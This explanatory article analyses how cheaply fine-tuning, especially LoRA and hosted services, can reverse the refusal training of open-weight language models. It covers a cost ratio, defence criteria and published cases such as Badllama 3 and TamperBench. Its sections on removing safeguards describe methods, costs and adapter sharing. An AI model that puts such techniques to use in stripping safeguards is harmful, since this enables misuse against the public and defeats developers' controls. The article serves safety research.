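# Weak and strong embedded alignment: when fine-tuning can cheaply reverse a model's alignment

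## What do weak and strong embedded alignment mean?

Embedded alignment is alignment that is stored in a language model's weights and is hard to undo without significant resources. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. Here, a model is aligned when it behaves as its developers intend, which for most chat models includes declining to help with things like building weapons. But anyone who has a copy of the weights can train the model further, which can remove that behaviour.

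Embedded alignment is weak when little data and modest hardware are enough to train it away, and strong when reversing it takes about as many resources as building a new model. The term "weak embedded alignment" is somewhat misleading, because it describes alignment that has failed to embed. A model can fall anywhere between these two extremes, which are orders of magnitude apart.

### How a model gets its alignment

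A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its developers start with random weights and improve them by training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each step, a program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Good prediction requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so almost everything the model knows comes from this stage.

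Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. The training works as before, but the examples now show instructions with good responses to them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high score, usually follows. Refusal training is part of this later work and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For example, the model now politely declines a harmful chemistry question that the base model would have answered, although most of the chemistry is still in its weights. The training has changed the model's disposition, which is what it tends to do with what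 it knows.

Alignment training therefore comes late and is small compared with the training before it. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that aligning a model only after its core capabilities are in place leaves it easy to misalign and without deep-rooted values.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers, outsiders can only send requests, and the company can filter those requests, ban users or refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Nobody supervises what people do with their copies, and nobody can recall them. The same is true of stolen weights. The company's filters and bans don't apply to these copies, so the only safeguard left is whatever training has put into the weights, and anyone who has a copy can keep training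 it.

Some people who hold a model will do harmful fine-tuning, which aims to remove safeguards or add a harmful ability. Many more do benign fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose, such as improving how the model summarizes contracts, and may weaken its safeguards by accident. Alignment has to survive both kinds of fine-tuning to be embedded in any useful sense.

### The proposal behind the distinction

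The weak and strong cases come from a footnote to a proposal on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. The author worried that if a company built artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, in something like today's industrial and political conditions, it would almost certainly soon lose exclusive control of the system through leaks and espionage. Progress in alignment might not help, because a thief could take the weights before the company had started alignment work. Weights copied halfway through pretraining would contain much of the finished model's knowledge but none of its refusals.

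The author therefore concluded that a developer should build the model to refuse malicious use at every stage of training, so that no unaligned system exists along the way. This requirement is demanding, but it was less hopeless than it sounds because only a few companies looked likely to build such a system and would have to adopt the method.

The proposed method was to merge the two stages. The author described a model as working in one mode when it predicts text and in another when it responds to instructions or carries out tasks. Developers would train both modes together from the start, aligning the second while the model kept absorbing knowledge in the first. The author thought that just mixing some instruction data into the pretraining text would probably do little, since the model would treat the examples as more text to predict. So the model would also learn to label each token with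 the mode it was in. The author hoped these labels would be harder for an attacker to strip out than a special marker at the start of a reply.

The author acknowledged that even alignment that began early might vanish after very light fine-tuning, in which case it would have little value. The footnote came from asking whether early alignment would be harder to undo. The author noted that undoing alignment differs from making a network forget, because an attacker who removes refusals wants to keep the model's knowledge and change only what the model does with it.

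The suggested first experiments were cheap and harmless. One was to fine-tune a model on random text and see how long it kept writing grammatically. Another was to swap the colours of objects in a dataset and count how many examples it took before the model described bananas as red. A third was to compare facts learned early in training with facts learned late, to see which were harder to reverse. The author admitted that the results would be weak evidence, since alignment is probably more delicate than grammar. Researchers have since tested the idea of starting early. In one such test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum survey of this work, counts theirs as the third academic paper on it.

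The footnote defines alignment as weakly embedded if someone can afford to fine-tune it away, with a small amount of data and a quick run on light hardware. Alignment is strongly embedded if reversing it costs about as much as building a new model. The author immediately doubted that the distinction was worth drawing, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead, lets individuals fine-tune language models for hundreds of dollars.

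The footnote's doubt is reasonable for the models of the time, but it doesn't refute the distinction, because a cheap fine-tuning run may not be enough to reverse a model's alignment. LoRA lowers the cost of each training step, but it doesn't determine how many steps or how much data an attacker needs. If a model kept refusing until someone had trained it on a trillion tokens, no individual could undo its alignment for hundreds of dollars, even with LoRA. The footnote does raise the question of whether any model is strongly aligned, which experiments would have to answer. Even if none is, the strong category can still be a useful standard for comparison.

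### Four conditions for a defence

The footnote does not specify when alignment counts as reversed, or whether a defence may ruin the model while protecting it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines more exactly what a defence against harmful fine-tuning would have to achieve. It starts from the premise that a model is fundamentally unsafe if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves before they do.

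In this framework, the attacker takes a model that someone has already released or lost and trains it on harmful prompts paired with the responses the attacker wants, until the compute budget runs out. The attacker has enough data to do real damage but too little compute to train a language model from scratch. In what Rosati and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker holds the weights and can change anything, including the model's architecture. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only pay to use a fine-tuning service that the defender runs.

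Let f measure how harmful the outputs of the defended model M* are, for instance using the score from a program that detects toxic text. The defender chooses a threshold φ, the most harm they will accept, and the attack succeeds once training pushes f above φ. Rosati and colleagues discuss two thresholds. The strict one is the harmfulness of the original safeguarded model before any attack, so the defence holds only if the attacker gains nothing. The looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They would not count meeting the looser standard as a real defence, though they allow it as an early research goal on difficult datasets.

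A defended model is "immunized", in their vocabulary, if it meets these conditions:

- Resistance: training the model towards harm fails, or takes a long time. This covers stripping out existing safeguards as well as teaching the model a harmful task that it could not do before.
- Stability: the defended model does harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one. If g measures ability on some reference set of tasks, g should come out nearly the same for both models.
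- Generalization: the defence holds against harmful examples that the defender never saw.
- Trainability: people can still fine-tune the defended model for harmless purposes, in about as many steps as the undefended model would need.

Without stability the problem would be trivial, since a developer could protect a model perfectly by filling its weights with random numbers. Rosati and colleagues also ask that the defended model be no easier to trick with prompts than the original, to rule out defences that trade one weakness for another.

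Generalization has an easier and a harder version. In the easier version, the developer and the attacker use different examples of the same kind of harm, such as toxic comments. In the harder version, they use different kinds of harm; for example, the developer prepares the model against toxic text, and the attacker trains it to answer dangerous questions. According to the framework, it is an open question how much anyone can expect of a defence in the harder version. The question matters a lot in practice because an attacker has no reason to pick the harms the developer prepared for.

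Trainability, meaning that a model can still be fine-tuned for harmless uses, is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. But if a defence blocks harmless uses too, many well-meaning people will want to break it, and others will then be able to use their methods. I would be tempted to call trainability a requirement for open-weight models, which people download largely to adapt them. People would have the same reason to break any form of strong embedded alignment that blocked harmless fine-tuning.

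### Two meanings of "strong"

Rosati and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" differently. Under strong resistance, no amount of training succeeds, because f stays at or below φ at every step t, however large the attacker's budget. Under weak resistance, the attacker would eventually succeed, but only after more steps than the budget covers. The defender then tries to make the number of steps as large as possible.

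Strong embedded alignment falls under their weak resistance, because an attacker who can afford roughly the cost of a new model can reverse it. Weak embedded alignment may provide no meaningful resistance, since almost any attacker can afford to remove it. Readers who assume "strong" means the same thing for alignment and for resistance will greatly overestimate the protection that strong embedded alignment provides.

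The resources needed to train a new model also set a natural ceiling on how much resistance to reversal is useful. An attacker in the white-box setting with unlimited compute can discard the weights and train a replacement from scratch, and no property of the old weights can prevent that. The framework excludes this case by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources to do so. Rosati and colleagues leave attackers who have them to compute governance, meaning rules about who gets to use large amounts of computing power. Once reversal takes as many resources as replacement, making it harder gains the defender nothing, because a sensible attacker would train the replacement instead.

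Strong resistance could still make sense against attackers below that ceiling. Rosati and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights as one way to achieve it. But these methods restrict who can modify the weights, which is different from using training to embed alignment deeply in them.

The framework's limits also apply to any measure built on it. It covers supervised fine-tuning, where attackers supply examples of the responses they want, but not attacks that use reinforcement learning or edit the weights directly. It also assumes that the model was safe to begin with, which its authors say is not yet true of language models.

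### The reversal cost ratio

Counting training steps works well for comparing two defences on one model. It is less helpful for deciding whether alignment is weak or strong, because strong alignment is defined relative to the cost of training a new model, which a step count leaves out. The reversal cost ratio includes it by dividing the cost of removing a model's alignment by the cost of training that model. A ratio near zero means the alignment is weak, and a ratio near one means it is strong. The term is not standard in the literature, but the ratio follows directly from the footnote.

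If compute stands in for cost, the ratio becomes very simple. Let N be the number of parameters, which is another word for weights. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, 4N. Training therefore costs about 6N operations per token. With D tokens of pretraining and d tokens of fine-tuning:

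pretraining compute ≈ 6ND

fine-tuning compute ≈ 6Nd

reversal cost ratio ≈ 6Nd / 6ND = d / D

Here d is the total number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, so ten passes over 100,000 tokens count as a million. The formula assumes full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If one million tokens of fine-tuning are enough to remove the model's alignment, removing it takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. The ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute is then one million divided by 15 trillion, or about 7 in 100 million. The table also shows how long each run would take on a single processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

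| Fine-tuning tokens | Operations | Reversal cost ratio | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 7 in 100 million | 2 minutes |
| 1 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 7 in 100,000 | 33 hours |
| 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10²² | one tenth | 5.7 years |
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | one | 57 years |

Even a ratio of one tenth, which it would be generous to call strong, would mean the alignment survived 1.5 trillion tokens of training meant to remove it. A defence that made removal take a thousand times as much training as in the first row would be a real achievement, but the attacker would still finish in a day and a half.

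N cancels out of the formula because a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute per token to both pretrain and fine-tune. Size therefore affects the ratio only if it changes how many tokens removal takes. If D doubles and removal still takes a million tokens, the ratio halves, even though the attacker needs as much compute as before. The ratio is a good guide to how removal compares with starting over, but whether a particular attacker can afford removal depends on its absolute cost. For a small model, even a tenth of the training cost may be easy to afford.

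The ratio also depends on which copy of the model the attacker has. It is zero for a base model, which has no refusal training to remove. In terms of the ratio, the LessWrong author's worry is that a company might achieve a high ratio for its finished model and still lose an earlier snapshot with a ratio of zero.

The ratio is exact only if "removal" is defined, and the immunization conditions provide most of a definition. An attack has removed a model's alignment when f has passed φ and the model's ability g is still close to what it was. An attack that leaves the model producing nonsense has removed the refusals only in a trivial sense. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest attack that meets this standard. One cheap success is therefore enough to show that a model's alignment is weak, but the failure of an expensive attack doesn't show that it is strong, because nobody can test every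 attack. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues ask researchers to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

### What compute leaves out

Compute is the easiest cost to calculate, but it is often a small part of the total. If the processor in the example rents for two dollars an hour, the two-minute run costs about seven cents and the pretraining about a million dollars. If the attacker also spends 10,000 dollars on skilled labour to get the run to work, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the pretraining cost rises from 7 in 100 million to about 1 in 100. That is still far less than the cost of a new model, especially as the million dollars leaves out the labour of the people who built the original.

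Obtaining data can cost more than processing it. Someone has to write, collect or generate the examples, and good examples may be scarce for specialized harms. Rosati and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the attacker has enough data. It would be hard to ignore at the far end of the table, where the attacker needs 1.5 trillion tokens of suitable text, as much as a pretraining dataset. The denominator also omits some costs, because it counts the processing of the pretraining text but not the work of gathering and cleaning it, or what the developer later spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

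Expertise is hard to price because people share it. The first person to break a new defence may need months and good knowledge of the field. If they publish their code, the next person needs an afternoon, and if they publish the modified weights, the next person only has to download them. A ratio that includes labour can therefore fall sharply after one success, even though the model hasn't changed.

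The numerator should also include failed attempts. An attacker may need many runs before one removes the refusals and leaves the model's abilities intact, and each result needs checking. This hardly matters in the example above, where a hundred runs of a million tokens each bring the compute ratio to about 7 in a million. It matters far more when a defence makes attacks unreliable, because counting only the successful run would understate the resources the attack required.

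## What did LoRA change about the cost of fine-tuning?

*Proposal align systems earlier in training*, the LessWrong post that the weak and strong cases come from, put the price of fine-tuning with LoRA at hundreds of dollars. LoRA cut the memory that a run needs by a factor of eight or more and the size of the file that people have to share by a factor of thousands, but it cut the computation by only about a third.

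### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning amounts to adding a second matrix of the same size, called the update, to W.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the update could be much simpler than W itself. The rank of a matrix measures how many independent patterns it contains. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can have a rank as high as 4,096, but one of rank 8 is just the product of two thin matrices, one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows. LoRA forces the update to have a low rank r, which the user chooses:

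1. Freeze W, so that training can't change it.
2. Place two thin matrices beside it, B with r columns and A with r rows. The layer now computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx.
3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
4. Train on the new data as usual, but adjust only A and B.
5. Add BA to W. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model runs at its old speed. Subtracting BA brings back the original W.

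For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, A and B have 32,768 numbers each. LoRA therefore trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. In some of Hu and colleagues' tests on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, although the matrices could have had a rank as high as 12,288.

The trained pair of matrices, for however many layers the user picks, is called an adapter.

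### Memory

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its weights. The program must also hold the gradient, which records how each weight should change, and the data used by the optimizer, which makes those changes. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. *ZeRO* (2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's averages.

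With LoRA, a frozen weight needs only the first 2 bytes. The other 14 apply just to the adapter, which is tiny. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic looks like this (a GPU is the kind of processor that does most AI training, and the large ones often have 80 GB of memory):

| Method | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 70 billion parameters | 80 GB GPUs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
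| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| QLoRA, frozen weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB | 1 |

Published figures for full fine-tuning are often lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives at least 560 GB for a model of this size (8 bytes per parameter), probably because it assumes an optimizer that uses less memory. Its figure for LoRA, 145 GB, is close to the one in the table.

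When Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, the memory needed for fine-tuning fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Almost all of the remaining memory held the frozen model, since its 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 2 bytes each. Any further saving had to come from reducing the memory those weights used.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Dettmers and colleagues spaced those values to suit the bell curve that a model's weights usually follow. The program converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it multiplies by them, and the adapter stays at 16 bits throughout. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. They calculated that ordinary fine-tuning would have taken more than 780 GB.

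These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps while it computes the gradients. Activations add a modest amount of memory. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured about 43 GB for a 4-bit run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the calculation gives 35 GB. The 8-billion-parameter version took a little over 8 GB, which fits on a gaming PC's graphics card. Full fine-tuning of that model would need about 128 GB by the 16-byte rule.

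### Computation

LoRA saves much less computation, because the frozen weights still have to do their part. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company that sells fine-tuning as a service, works this out for a single matrix with n rows and n columns. Full fine-tuning multiplies by n² numbers three times for each token:

- once to compute the layer's output, Wx
- once to pass the error back to the layer before
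- once to work out how each number in W should change

LoRA skips the third step, since W won't change. It can't skip the other two, because the adapter's gradients depend on what the frozen layers do. The adapter adds 6nr multiplications of its own, so

LoRA computation / full fine-tuning computation = (2n² + 6nr) / 3n² = 2/3 + 2r/n

For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, this comes to about 67%. The count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. Hu and colleagues saw a slightly smaller saving in practice. Each GPU processed 43.1 training tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 without, so each token took about a quarter less time.

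LoRA therefore reduces the numerator of the reversal cost ratio from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4. If removing the alignment takes a million tokens of fine-tuning and the model was pretrained on 15 trillion, the ratio falls from 7 in 100 million to about 4 in 100 million. Longer pretraining has lowered the ratio more than LoRA has. Thinking Machines' model Inkling was trained on more than 45 trillion tokens, according to Doubleword's *Inkling* page, so the ratio for the same removal would be about 2 in 100 million even with full fine-tuning.

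### Sharing the result

An adapter can be saved as a separate file. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model. Storing a hundred adapted versions therefore took about 354 GB, for one copy of GPT-3 and a hundred adapters, instead of 35 TB for a hundred full models. In *FinLoRA*, the rank-8 adapters for the 70-billion-parameter model had 22 million parameters, or about 45 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

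If someone removes a model's refusals this way and posts the adapter, anyone with the same model can download the file in seconds and add it to their copy. They need no training data, no knowledge of fine-tuning and no hardware beyond what it takes to run the model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public supply of ready-made adapters on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, so the means of distribution already exist. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) say in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that LoRA spread faster among open-source developers because adapters are easy to store and swap.

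Even before LoRA, the first person to remove a model's alignment could upload all 140 GB of the modified model for others to download. Adapters aren't always small either. At rank 256 on every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, Thinking Machines' adapter had 700 million parameters, or about 1.4 GB. An adapter is also of little use with any model other than the one it was trained on, so someone has to remove the alignment again for each new release.

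### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The savings above depend on LoRA needing no more tokens than full fine-tuning and producing an equally good model. Otherwise, an attacker could use cheaper hardware but would have to train for longer or accept a worse model.

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 91.3 with LoRA and 91.1 with full fine-tuning. They had put adapters only on the attention matrices, which move information between tokens. When Dettmers and colleagues used the standard attention-only setup on a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. It matched full fine-tuning once they also adapted the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters.

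The evidence for QLoRA was weaker than its reputation suggests. Dettmers and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, because full fine-tuning of larger ones needed too much hardware. They compared it with 16-bit LoRA on models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, where QLoRA scored 53.1% on a broad multiple-choice exam and 16-bit LoRA scored 53.0%.

Later comparisons were less favorable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several. In one, LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks. In another, on code and mathematics, adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched it for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, where the model trains on large amounts of new text. In some of the early studies that reported a tie, researchers had also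 chosen their best model using the same data on which they reported its score.

*LoRA Without Regret* explains much of the disagreement. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and, for every condition, separately tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. With the rates tuned and adapters on every layer, high-rank LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters matched it at first but then learned more slowly, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

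In this account, LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough parameters to hold what the model learns from the data. Most fine-tuning datasets are small enough for this, but pretraining datasets are far too big. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with very large batches, where the model processes many examples before each weight update, and a higher rank didn't help. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that an adapter can store a limited amount of new knowledge, and that the limit rises with rank. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated a 1-billion-parameter model's knowledge of events, and found that the smallest adapters did slightly worse than full training while the larger ones matched or slightly beat it.

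Newer versions of LoRA don't seem to perform much better than the original. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared several with the original across a range of ranks and found differences of at most about 2% on mathematics and code.

Reinforcement learning needs even fewer trainable parameters than supervised fine-tuning. A supervised example teaches the model something at every token, but a reward for a right or wrong answer carries about one bit. Thinking Machines estimated that one of its mathematics runs contained at most 320,000 bits of useful information, while a rank-1 adapter for the same model had 3 million parameters. Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used a modified form of LoRA to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters,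 which take up 26 bytes. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Similar problems may have appeared in the pretraining data, so the training perhaps drew out an ability the model already had.

The clearest failure comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained models to follow procedures with many branches, such as handling an insurance claim, using example conversations that never spelled the procedure out. Another model then scored each trained model from 1 to 5 on whether it had carried out the procedure correctly:

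| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Technical support | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

In travel booking, the LoRA models finished nearly all of their conversations but skipped decisions or ended in the wrong place. Dennis and colleagues also found that the best possible rank-128 approximation of the full fine-tuning updates would have captured only 43 to 51% of them, measured by the squared size of the changes.

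Limited capacity doesn't easily explain these results, since the datasets had only a few thousand conversations each. The two studies may differ because they measured different things. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines measured loss, the error in predicting the next token. Dennis and colleagues found that LoRA reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on travel booking (0.81 against 0.89) but still followed the procedure worse. Models with equal loss may therefore behave differently. However, they tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and its travel scores fell as the rank rose, which a shortage of capacity wouldn't explain. When they used a second model as the judge, every comparison went in the same direction, but the gaps were smaller.

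Removing refusals looks much more like the tasks on which LoRA does well. The attacker wants to change the disposition of a model that can already produce most of the answers, and doesn't need to teach it a 55-step procedure. Adding a complicated harmful skill would be less like those tasks. LoRA might even suit an attacker better than full fine-tuning in one respect. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA leaves a model's outputs closer to those of the original, and removing refusals only counts as a success if the model keeps its abilities.

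Safety experiments are still hard to compare because their settings differ. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that two highly cited methods for protecting safeguards during LoRA training were tested with different layers, ranks, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data.

### What fine-tuning costs in late 2026

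The H100, an 80 GB data-centre GPU from Nvidia, rents for about $2 to $12 an hour. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon lists a prepaid server with eight H100s at $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

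At the median price and the 400 trillion operations a second assumed earlier, full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $1 in GPU time per million tokens. LoRA reduces that to about 66 cents. There is a larger difference in how much hardware the user has to rent at once. Full fine-tuning needs at least 14 GPUs, which in practice means two servers of eight, at about $54 an hour, while QLoRA needs one GPU, at $3.39 an hour.

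The gap widens for the largest models. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes 16 TB of memory, which requires 200 GPUs. These would rent for nearly $700 an hour, but 200 may be hard to rent at short notice, and few individuals have the skills to run that many together. With LoRA, the frozen weights can be stored at 4 bits each and take up 500 GB, which fits on a single server of eight GPUs that rents for about $27 an hour.

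Hosted services take away most of that work as well. Thinking Machines runs one called Tinker, where users supply the data and pay by the token. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported last December that Tinker had opened to everyone and added Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, lists these prices for a million tokens of training from July 17:

| Model | Price per million training tokens |
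|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $3.72 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $4.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $6.60 |

The big models are cheap for their size because they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For small models, Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the GPU time alone. An attacker would also have to keep the company from blocking the job, so these prices are a better guide to the general cost of fine-tuning than to what an attacker would choose to pay.

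### Does LoRA make the distinction pointless?

The footnote's figure of hundreds of dollars now looks high. At Tinker's price, training a model from the trillion-parameter Kimi family on a hundred million tokens costs 484 dollars. LoRA only partly explains the low cost. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would also cost well under a hundred dollars at today's rental prices, provided the user could get the GPUs and set them up. If a million tokens is enough to remove a model's alignment, that alignment is weak even without LoRA.

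LoRA let one person with a rented GPU, or a gaming PC if the model is small, do fine-tuning that had previously required a team with a cluster. Everyone else could then download the result. This matters a great deal for the safety of open-weight models.

LoRA doesn't affect the definition of strong embedded alignment, because it doesn't make a new model any cheaper to build. The same LessWrong post assumes that only a few labs would build the most capable systems, and defends this by noting that methods like LoRA only make fine-tuning easier. If removing a 70-billion-parameter model's alignment took 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of its pretraining data, the GPU time would cost about 1.5 million dollars with full fine-tuning. LoRA would lower that to about a million dollars, if it worked at all.

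LoRA might not work here, because 1.5 trillion tokens is a pretraining-sized dataset, and datasets that large exceed an adapter's capacity. Whether it would work depends on why removal took so long. If the attacker had to teach the model a huge amount of new material, a small adapter would reach its capacity early in training. But if training was just making slow progress on a simple change, the adapter would have ample capacity, and LoRA would still save a third of the computation.

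A defender might therefore try to make removal require a high-rank update, so that LoRA fails even on a small dataset, as it did on the insurance claims. That would stop people who have only one GPU, but anyone who could rent two servers for an afternoon could still use full fine-tuning. The reversal cost ratio would rise only from about 4 in 100 million to about 7 in 100 million.

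## What does it cost to remove refusal training from today's models?

Removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than three dollars in GPU time in 2024, and the model kept its general abilities. Researchers have since removed refusals from smaller models by training on a single prompt. Compute now costs so little that recent studies mostly measure how little data is needed and whether refusals are harder to remove from some models than from others.

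### The first removals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that people could undo safety training with a tiny dataset through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights. They confirmed the result on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) described that work in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* and undid the safety training of the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters.

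Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on one GPU to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat to stop refusing harmful requests. They spent less than $200, including the cost of the training examples. Refusals fell from 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) to 5 (0.6%), while the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 62% to 63%. The model also stopped refusing most requests for copyrighted text, although the training examples hadn't covered copyright.

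They also tried a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. With it, the original models still refused 35 to 55% of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reduced the cost much further. Removing the safeguards from Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one A100 GPU, the predecessor to Nvidia's H100, and cost less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, or took half an hour on a free cloud service. The models' scores on exam-style tests barely changed. Volkov estimated that removing a model's safeguards had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

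These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success and understate the price. Volkov counted any attempt to answer as a success, even if it was gibberish, and judged the quality of the answers only by eye. The price leaves out the training data, between 5,000 and 18,000 question-and-answer pairs that earlier projects in the same series had produced.

### The reversal cost ratio for Llama 3

Meta's model card for Llama 3 puts the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter version at 6.4 million GPU-hours on H100s. Volkov's 45-minute run took 0.75 GPU-hours, so

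reversal cost ratio ≈ 0.75 / 6,400,000 ≈ 12 in 100 million

An H100 is up to three times as fast as an A100, so the ratio in actual computation may be as low as 4 in 100 million. Both figures are close to the ratio in the earlier example, where an 8-billion-parameter model loses its alignment after a million tokens of fine-tuning.

Removing refusal training still costs far less than pretraining under higher estimates of the attacker's costs. At the recent median price of $3.39 an hour, the pretraining would cost about $21.7 million. Suppose the attacker spends a total of $100 on 40 runs to get one that works, $200 on data and $10,000 on skilled labour. The total is $10,300, or about 1/2,100 of the pretraining cost.

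Nearly all of that cost is labour, and people who download the result don't pay for it. Volkov's adapter is smaller than 100 MB, and Volkov says someone else had published a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals within 20 days. Llama 3's alignment is clearly weak by the definition in the LessWrong footnote.

### TamperBench

It is hard to compare models using these results, because most studies have used their own attacks, training settings and measures of harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

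Every model went through nine kinds of tampering:

- Two are benign fine-tuning, with and without LoRA, and represent accidents.
- Three are fine-tuning on harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA and a multilingual version.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the harmful training examples.
- One leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's internal calculations while it runs.

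An attack can fail just because the attacker chose poor settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, 7,560 in total, and kept the most harmful result for each pairing. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores highly if the model complies and its answer is specific and convincing.

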